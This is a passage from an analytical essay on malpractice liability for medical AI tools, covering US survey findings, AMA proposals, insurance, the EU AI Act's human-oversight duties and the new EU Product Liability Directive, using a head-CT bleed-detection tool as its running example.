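| AI advised the standard dose, doctor gave it | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| AI advised the standard dose, doctor gave another | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| AI advised another dose, doctor gave it | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| AI advised another dose, doctor gave the standard one | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

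The two middle rows describe a doctor who gave a nonstandard dose, which Americans rated 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended it. The first and last rows describe a doctor who gave the standard dose, and the AI's support again raised the rating by 0.42 points. Americans thus treated the AI much like a second opinion, which made either choice look more reasonable. Among German physicians, the AI's support raised the rating of a nonstandard dose by 0.76 points, and the smaller difference for the standard dose could be due to chance. The German public rated a nonstandard dose almost no higher when the AI had recommended it.

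Doctors who rejected unusual advice did not fare significantly worse than doctors who accepted it. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not stop doctors from using AI and leaves them free to accept or reject AI advice that departs from standard care. Their American results match those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which used the same scenario. Doctors risk the most blame when they reject an AI recommendation that most doctors would have followed without the AI.

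These differences were modest, and every average was above the middle of the scale, so participants generally found the decisions acceptable. The researchers excluded almost half of the Americans for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks. The physicians came from four university hospitals and may judge differently from the specialists whom courts appoint.

Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care may come to include the use of AI. If nearly all radiologists used a tool that finds bleeds, a patient could argue that a competent radiologist would have used it. If most of them looked again at every flagged scan, a doctor who didn't would fall below the standard, even if no written rule required it. Even then, not every wrongly dismissed alarm would be negligence, because competent doctors would still make some mistakes.

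### The doctor's bind

Suppose a radiologist examines a flagged scan carefully and still thinks there is a 2% chance of a bleed. If she orders a further test for 100 such patients, two of them benefit and 98 have a needless test. This is worthwhile if missing a bleed does more than 49 times as much harm as a needless test, which may well be true. If she instead thinks the chance is one in 1,000, missing a bleed would have to do more than 999 times as much harm, and the test could easily be a mistake.

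Her legal risk pushes her to order the test in both cases. Patients seldom sue over an unnecessary scan, but she could be sued for dismissing a bleed that the AI flagged. Doctors call ordering tests for this reason defensive medicine. Baird told Penn State that disagreeing with AI is too risky for radiologists, and that patients then suffer anxiety, discomfort and extra tests. In Payne (2024), *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors*, Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, says no defence lawyer wants a jury to hear that the doctor ignored several alerts that could have saved the patient.

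Doctors can't escape blame by always trusting the AI or always trusting themselves. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study in Singapore, the AI flagged cancer in 236 readings where a consultant did not. The AI was right in 157 and the consultant in 79. Consultants who always deferred to the AI in these cases would have found many more cancers but raised 79 false alarms. Test sets like the one in this study contain a far higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening does, so in practice a larger share of such alarms would be false.

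Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that society expects doctors to know exactly when to rely on AI and when to override it, which they called a superhuman demand. According to the passage quoted in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls the technology. Patil and her colleagues noted that people consistently hold physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, much as Avery's participants blamed whoever had received control from a machine.

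In the trials, dermatologists and pathologists often misjudged when to follow the AI, which supports the claim that expecting doctors to always judge this correctly is unrealistic. If these doctors are typical, a rule that requires perfect judgment will punish ordinary performance. This doesn't excuse a doctor who never looked at the flagged area, because looking doesn't take superhuman ability.

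### The case for holding the doctor responsible

The Federation of State Medical Boards holds the clinician ultimately responsible, even when a hospital supplied the AI. Payne reports that each state may adopt, change or ignore the Federation's guidance. The guidance nevertheless matches the usual legal position. Brian Anderson, who heads the industry group Coalition for Health AI, said in Tanner (2026), *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, that in most American states health care providers are the liable party when something goes wrong while they are using an AI tool.

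A good argument for this rule is that it is clear. The patient knows whom to hold accountable, and the doctor knows before she acts that the decision is hers. She has met the patient, can examine him again and can obtain facts the AI never received. If five organisations shared the responsibility, each could assume that another had checked, like the lawyers who signed the same brief. The boards can also enforce the rule by taking away a doctor's licence.

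Doctors want to keep the authority that comes with this role, which makes it hard for them to refuse responsibility for the final decision. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), insisted in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop".

But the rule can also justify weak checks on the software. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer quoted by Payne, says that when Congress passed a law on decision-support software in 2016, the view was that federal regulation was unnecessary because the doctor still made the decision. That makes sense if the doctor can recognise a bad recommendation. If she can't, neither she nor the regulator is guarding against the software's errors, even if she is held liable for them afterwards.

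### The case for whoever can prevent the harm

The AMA published a framework in October 2026 that gives separate duties to doctors, developers and health care organisations. According to Tanner, the association wants responsibility to fall on the party best placed to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or reduce the harm. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, summarises the AMA's view that doctors should not have to protect patients from injury by AI when so much of its design and use is outside their control.

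In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose a developer could correct an AI tool's weakness on thin bleeds for $2 million, and doctors will use the tool on ten million scans, so the correction costs 20 cents per scan. If radiologists instead provided the same protection by spending an extra minute on each scan, it would cost $5 per scan in their time. A rule that makes only radiologists pay for missed bleeds gives the developer little reason to correct the weakness.

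The answer depends on what went wrong:

| What happened | Who could best have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The AI missed a kind of bleed that ordinary testing would have revealed | The developer |
| The AI used an old laboratory result that the doctor could not see | The developer or the hospital that connected the systems |
| The radiologist had too little time to examine flagged scans | The hospital |
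| The radiologist dismissed a correct alarm without looking | The radiologist |
| The radiologist looked carefully and misjudged a difficult scan | Perhaps nobody |

The last row resembles the case of the radiologist who read the scan twice. She may have done what any competent radiologist would do, and the AI worked as intended. If so, nobody was negligent, and malpractice law would give the patient no compensation. More than half of the participants still decided against her, perhaps because they wanted someone held responsible for the patient's brain damage.

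In November 2026, the AMA went further and called for laws that protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the association also wants developers to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The AMA argues that a hospital, insurer or vendor that requires doctors to use a particular AI product should be responsible if it causes a harmful error. This argument is persuasive because a doctor who can't decline a tool hasn't chosen its risks.

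A general liability shield for doctors is harder to defend. A radiologist who accepts the AI's answer without properly reading the scan may not have used the tool as intended, and the developer will say that it intended her to check. If the law protects her anyway, she has less reason to check. The AMA represents doctors and so has an interest in shielding them, although developers have an equal interest in saying that the doctor always decides.

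Applying the best-placed rule also costs more than blaming the doctor, because someone has to find out how the AI worked, what the hospital knew and how much time the doctor had. The patient may have to sue three parties who blame one another, and may be unable to prove a defect in the software. The European Union's new product liability law tries to make such defects easier to prove. Jurors can divide fault by percentages, as they did in the Tesla case, but only after both sides have paid for experts.

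### Contracts and insurance

A contract can undo a court's division of responsibility. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, notes that the association's framework targets indemnification clauses, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. Suppose a jury awards a patient $1 million and finds the developer 40% at fault. If the clinic has agreed to indemnify the developer, the clinic must cover the developer's $400,000 share. The developer then has less financial reason to prevent the next error, even though the jury thought it could have prevented this one. A large hospital may be able to refuse such a clause, but a small practice that needs the software probably can't.

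Developers can instead insure their own tools. Tanner reports that Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has malpractice insurance, and that the state was considering shared liability. Anderson thinks other companies may follow, particularly when their systems act with some independence. The AMA wants the law to require adequate insurance.

Insurance gives an injured patient someone who can pay, which matters if the developer is a small company that might fail. An insurer that charges more for tools with bad records would also give developers a reason to improve them. But insurers need claims data to set those prices, and little exists yet. AI also adds a risk that individual doctors don't pose, because one faulty update can harm patients in every clinic that uses the software on the same day. An insurer can't treat those claims as independent, and a policy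 that covers an ordinary year may be far too small for a year with a faulty update.

Insurance alone doesn't settle who was responsible. A developer's policy may pay only when the developer is legally liable, so a patient could still lose if a court decides that the doctor made the final decision. Anderson described a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will be responsible for AI agents and who will control them. Responsibility is harder to assign with agents because a clinician may not know why an agent took an action.

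### The few judgments so far

Courts have set few precedents on AI and malpractice. Most malpractice claims settle privately, and those that reach trial can take years. Experience with earlier technology suggests more cases will come. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites Berlin's finding that the first lawsuits came more than ten years after the introduction of ultrasound, eight years after CT, and four years after MRI.

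In 2023, the Supreme Court of Alabama decided a wrongful-death case about an algorithm-driven tool that screened people for heart abnormalities. According to Bettelheim, the software developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The tool was not a modern language model, and the decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but many developers could add the same term to their licences. Patients have usually never seen the agreement, and the term doesn't show whether the doctor could have noticed that the software was wrong.

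## The European Union's rules on oversight and product liability

The developer in the Alabama case escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives developers and hospitals duties that a licence cannot remove. A separate EU law on defective products governs when a developer must compensate an injured patient.

The AI Act's main oversight duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The tool that checks head CT scans for bleeding would be one, because it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before it goes on sale. Under the Act, the developer is the "provider" and the hospital is the "deployer".

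### What the developer must disclose

Article 13 requires a developer to write down a tool's known deficits. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, an online copy of the amended text, the instructions for use must give the tool's limitations, its tested accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or endanger someone's health. A developer who knows that the tool tends to miss thin bleeds close to the skull must therefore tell the hospital.

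The article does not specify how precise this warning must be. "May miss thin bleeds" is much less informative than "misses 30% of thin bleeds", but a radiologist could not use either warning to identify which scans to doubt.

Miss rates for groups of patients could help a radiologist more than an overall rate. Suppose the tool misses 60 bleeds in 10,000 scans, and 40 of the 60 are in the 1,000 scans of patients over 75 who take blood thinners. The hospital knows a patient's age and medication before anyone opens the scan, so it could send those 1,000 scans to a second radiologist. This would add 10% to the reading work and cover two thirds of the tool's misses. Article 13 of the AI Act requires figures for particular groups only "when appropriate", so a developer might argue that the hospital doesn't need them.

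The instructions must also describe any changes to the tool that the developer had already planned when the tool was first assessed. This gives the hospital some notice that a failure pattern its staff have learned may go out of date.

### What the tool must allow and the hospital must arrange

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, stop the system safely, and stay aware of automation bias.

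The developer can build safeguards into the tool, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. For thin bleeds, the tool might display a message on the scans of older patients who take blood thinners, and the hospital might be told to carry out the second reading. The Act requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there are exceptions for the police and border control.

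A stop button is of little help to a radiologist whose tool failed to mark a bleed, but it is useful to a hospital that finds out an update has made the tool worse.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, in this case the hospital, to follow the tool's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must monitor the tool and suspend it if it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed endangers patients. It must also report serious incidents and keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months.

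None of these articles gives an employed doctor duties of her own. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a research seminar report edited by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2025), the law professor Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explains that the developer has the main responsibility and must determine suitable oversight measures. The hospital then appoints the people who carry them out. A doctor who runs her own practice would be a deployer herself.

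The radiologist's duties come instead from her employer's instructions, the rules of her profession and her country's negligence law. In practice she should read the scan herself, take the warning about thin bleeds into account, reject the output when the evidence is against it, and report suspected failures. Article 14 only requires the tool to enable her to do these things. A developer can comply with the part on automation bias by explaining the bias to her well, even if she still trusts the tool too much.

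### When the duties begin

Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers said the delay was mainly because the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were not ready on time.

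Many tools may remain exempt for longer. A developer that has sold at least one unit of a model before the starting date can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore buy the head-CT tool in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption also gives developers a reason to leave a known weakness alone, because redesigning the tool to find thin bleeds may require them to meet all the high-risk rules. Medical-device law, which has its own safety requirements, applies whether or not they redesign the tool.

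In March, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected to a European Parliament plan that would have kept the "high-risk" label on medical devices but removed most of the duties attached to it. The final deal kept medical devices under the high-risk rules, though it moved industrial machinery out of them. MedTech Europe, which represents the medical device industry, reported this with regret in *AI Act deal lands* (2026).

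In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the AI Act's high-risk requirements would then no longer apply directly to medical devices. In *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), Taylor Wessing expects the dispute over medical AI to continue around this proposal. Under the July amendments, the Commission must also specify by August 2027 where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that developers need not meet the same requirement twice. This could limit Articles 13 and 14, but Article 26 is not among the listed provisions.

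Developers and deployers already have a duty, in force since February 2025, to attend to their staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. The original text required them to do their best to ensure a sufficient level. The amended text replaces this with a duty to "take measures to support" literacy, and specifies that they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual.

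### Which oversight conditions the law secures

An effective supervisor needs power over the outcome, access to the facts, self-control and fitting intentions. The AI Act deals with these very unevenly.

| Condition | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A way to override or stop the tool, and authority to use it | Whether a doctor suffers for using it |
| Access to the facts | Known limitations, accuracy figures and help with interpreting the output | Independent evidence about the individual patient |
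| Self-control | Awareness of automation bias, and "necessary support" | The time she has for each scan |
| Fitting intentions | Nothing directly | Targets that reward speed over care |

The Act secures only the supervisor's power reasonably well. It partly secures access to the facts, because the information it requires is about the tool and not the patient. It names one threat to self-control, automation bias, but does not limit the workload that makes it worse. A court could decide that "necessary support" includes enough time, but a hospital that allows 90 seconds per scan would surely argue that Article 26 also preserves its freedom to organise its own resources.

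The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has published advice that covers much of what these rules leave out. Its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) recommends that organisations give reviewers enough time and stable working conditions, and make sure they can override a system without fear of the consequences. Training should include examples of the system's actual failures, because research has found that experiencing failures in training can reduce automation bias. After an accident, an organisation should examine the alerts, the procedures and the workload instead of scapegoating the operator. The advice does not bind hospitals, and the EDPS states that it is not an interpretation of the law.

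Its examples show why intentions matter. From 2016 to 2019, an Australian government system called Robodebt matched tax records against welfare claims and produced notices demanding repayment. Employees were supposed to review the notices and had the power to stop wrong ones, but they had little reason to do so because their managers set targets for volume. Many approved notices without a proper check.

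The EDPS also describes an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A hospital that rewarded radiologists only for speed could get this result even if it met every requirement in Article 26.

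### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. He argues that the evidence suggests people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. If so, requiring a human reviewer makes a flawed tool look safe enough to use and lets its maker and buyer shift blame to the reviewer.

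Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to show that the tool is suitable for the decision and that experiments support the kind of oversight the agency proposes. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

This objection applies less to the AI Act than to a rule that only requires human oversight, because the Act also requires developers to manage risks, test the tool and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Article 14 treats oversight as protection against the remaining risk. Green's first step is also too general for medicine. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists using a fallible tool found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it.

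But that result came from testing a particular procedure, and nothing in Articles 13, 14 or 26 expressly requires such a test. A developer could decide that missed thin bleeds are an acceptable risk because a radiologist reads every scan, without measuring how many of those bleeds radiologists find after the tool marks a scan as clear. Green's objection applies in full to that decision. If radiologists find only a third, the developer has relied on a safeguard that mostly fails. An assessor could ask for the evidence, since the Act requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". But *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that nobody has set clear standards for when oversight is effective, or for when a reviewer understands a system's limitations well enough.

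### Institutions that distrust the overseers

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, asks how to design institutions that account for overseers who may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. He borrows from how democracies treat people in power. He argues that overseers should have to justify their decisions and should hold the job only for limited periods. Several people should share important decisions, and no single institution should have too much power. Outsiders should be able to see how the overseers perform and to challenge them.

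In a hospital, for example, a senior radiologist from another department could audit a sample of readings. The auditor would change every year, and the hospital would publish the results. Some of these ideas could backfire. If radiologists have to justify only their overrides, they may stop overriding the tool, so the hospital should also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where they agreed with it. Collective decisions can also fail, as they did for the lawyers who signed the same brief.

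Laux also wants evidence that oversight works. On a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute in February 2026, he described an employer who gives a new overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors and then ticks a box to record that she has been instructed. To find out whether the instructions work, the employer would have to test how she behaves afterwards. Laux conceded that such testing is slow and expensive compared with a checklist. He also warned that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human oversees it, and that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective.

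### Planting known errors

Researchers broadly agree on what to measure. Langer and colleagues list how often overseers detect and override wrong outputs, whether they follow the agreed procedure, and long-term outcomes. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of success, from lowest to highest: the person can take over when the system fails, she can identify its errors, and she and the system together do better than either alone. They also distinguish the radiologist who corrects a single report from the people who track the tool's performance over weeks and can have it retrained.

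Measuring how many errors a reviewer catches is hard because nobody knows about the ones that everyone missed. A hospital can address this by planting errors. It could take old scans in which the tool missed a thin bleed that later tests confirmed, and mix them into the radiologist's list with the tool's wrong output attached. Software would keep her report out of patients' records and then tell her the correct answer. Airports have long tested security staff in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. Anthropic's experiment, in which most testers approved dangerous commands, was also a test of this kind.

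One radiologist's score would be imprecise. If she found 25 of 50 planted bleeds in a year, her true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. With ten radiologists tested on 50 each, the hospital could estimate the department's average to within four or five percentage points. It should also count how often radiologists reject correct outputs, because otherwise one who rejected every output would get a perfect score.

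A test like this could show whether Article 13's disclosures help. The hospital could plant scans with thin bleeds before it passes on the developer's warning, and again a few months later. If radiologists find only half of the bleeds both times, the warning has made no visible difference and the hospital needs another safeguard, such as the second reading.

Planted errors can also make reviewers look better than they are, because people find a larger share of targets when targets are common. If a radiologist normally sees 60 bleeds a year that the tool missed, planting 50 more nearly doubles the number. This distorts the measurement but may be good for patients, since it keeps her alert and gives her practice on the cases the tool gets wrong. The greater danger is that managers use the scores to punish individuals, even when a low average across the department points to a bad procedure.

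Reviewers also need a workable plan for what to check. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades on 82 student test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every grade, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops did not measure which approach caught the most errors, but researchers could test this by planting errors in the grades.

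### What a patient must prove against the developer

A breach of the AI Act can lead to a fine, but the patient does not receive it. Compensation from the developer depends on the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. It therefore applies to new AI tools about 20 months before the AI Act's oversight duties apply to medical devices.

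The old directive left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one covers software, whether it runs on the hospital's computers or over the internet. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the new directive treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

Liability is strict, so the patient need not prove carelessness but must still prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One missed bleed does not prove a defect, since no tool finds every bleed. The existence of a better tool does not prove a defect either.

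According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer, such as the tool's developer, cannot make a defective product safe just by attaching a warning, and cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The instructions still matter because they affect what people can reasonably expect of the tool. A court will have to decide whether patients are entitled to expect a tool for finding bleeds to find thin ones, and no court has yet applied the new rules to such a case.

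A documented weakness can count against the developer. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, but a developer who described the weakness in its own manual cannot use this defence. In American law, a printed warning tends to shift liability towards the doctor who read it. Under the directive, a warning does much less to protect the developer against a patient's claim.

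The patient will rarely have the evidence she needs. Once she has made her claim plausible, the directive allows a court to order the developer to disclose relevant documents, such as its test results on thin bleeds, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the tool was defective.

The court also presumes a defect if the tool did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

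If Article 13 applied, a developer who knew about the tool's problem with thin bleeds and didn't disclose it would have broken a safety rule, and the patient could argue that the court should presume a defect. She can't make that argument until Article 13 applies to the tool, which could be a long time for a model that qualifies for the exemption. Until then she would have to rely on medical-device law, which also requires manufacturers to tell users about remaining risks.

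Causation is harder to show for a tool that only gives advice, because the tool does not injure the patient directly. The patient has to argue that a non-defective tool would have marked the bleed and that the radiologist would then have found it in time. The developer may reply that the bleed was so faint that the radiologist would have dismissed the mark.

### The effect of somebody else's fault

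If a defective tool and a negligent radiologist together cause a patient €1 million in losses, the developer owes the patient the full amount under the directive, because a third party's fault does not reduce what a manufacturer owes. The developer can then try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. In the Florida Autopilot case, by contrast, Tesla owed a third of the compensation because the jury assigned the rest of the fault to the driver.

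A court could reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was himself at fault, for example if a patient ignored clear advice to come back when his headache got worse. A driver hurt by his own car's software may therefore lose compensation because he was careless, but a doctor's carelessness does not reduce what his patient receives. A licence like the one in Alabama cannot limit what the developer owes the patient either, although the developer and the hospital can still agree on how to share the cost.

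### Claims against the hospital

The directive covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain. It does not usually cover a hospital that uses a tool badly, so a patient who blames her harm on a pace of forty scans an hour must sue under national negligence law. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. The proposal would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output or its failure to produce one. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

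This leaves the patient better equipped to sue the developer than the hospital, even when the hospital caused the harm. The logs could show what the tool displayed and how long the scan was open, but the AI Act requires the hospital to keep them for only six months, while the Product Liability Directive generally gives a patient three years to sue the developer. National rules on medical records may require hospitals to keep them longer. If the tool was not defective and nobody was negligent, the patient gets nothing from either claim. Sweden and Denmark reduce this problem with insurance schemes that compensate many avoidable treatment injuries, whether or not anyone was at fault.

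Even the new rights against developers depend on national parliaments. Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Germany's justice ministry, for example, published a draft law in September 2025. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient cannot use the directive directly against a private company. Judges there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, but the old laws contain nothing like the new presumptions.
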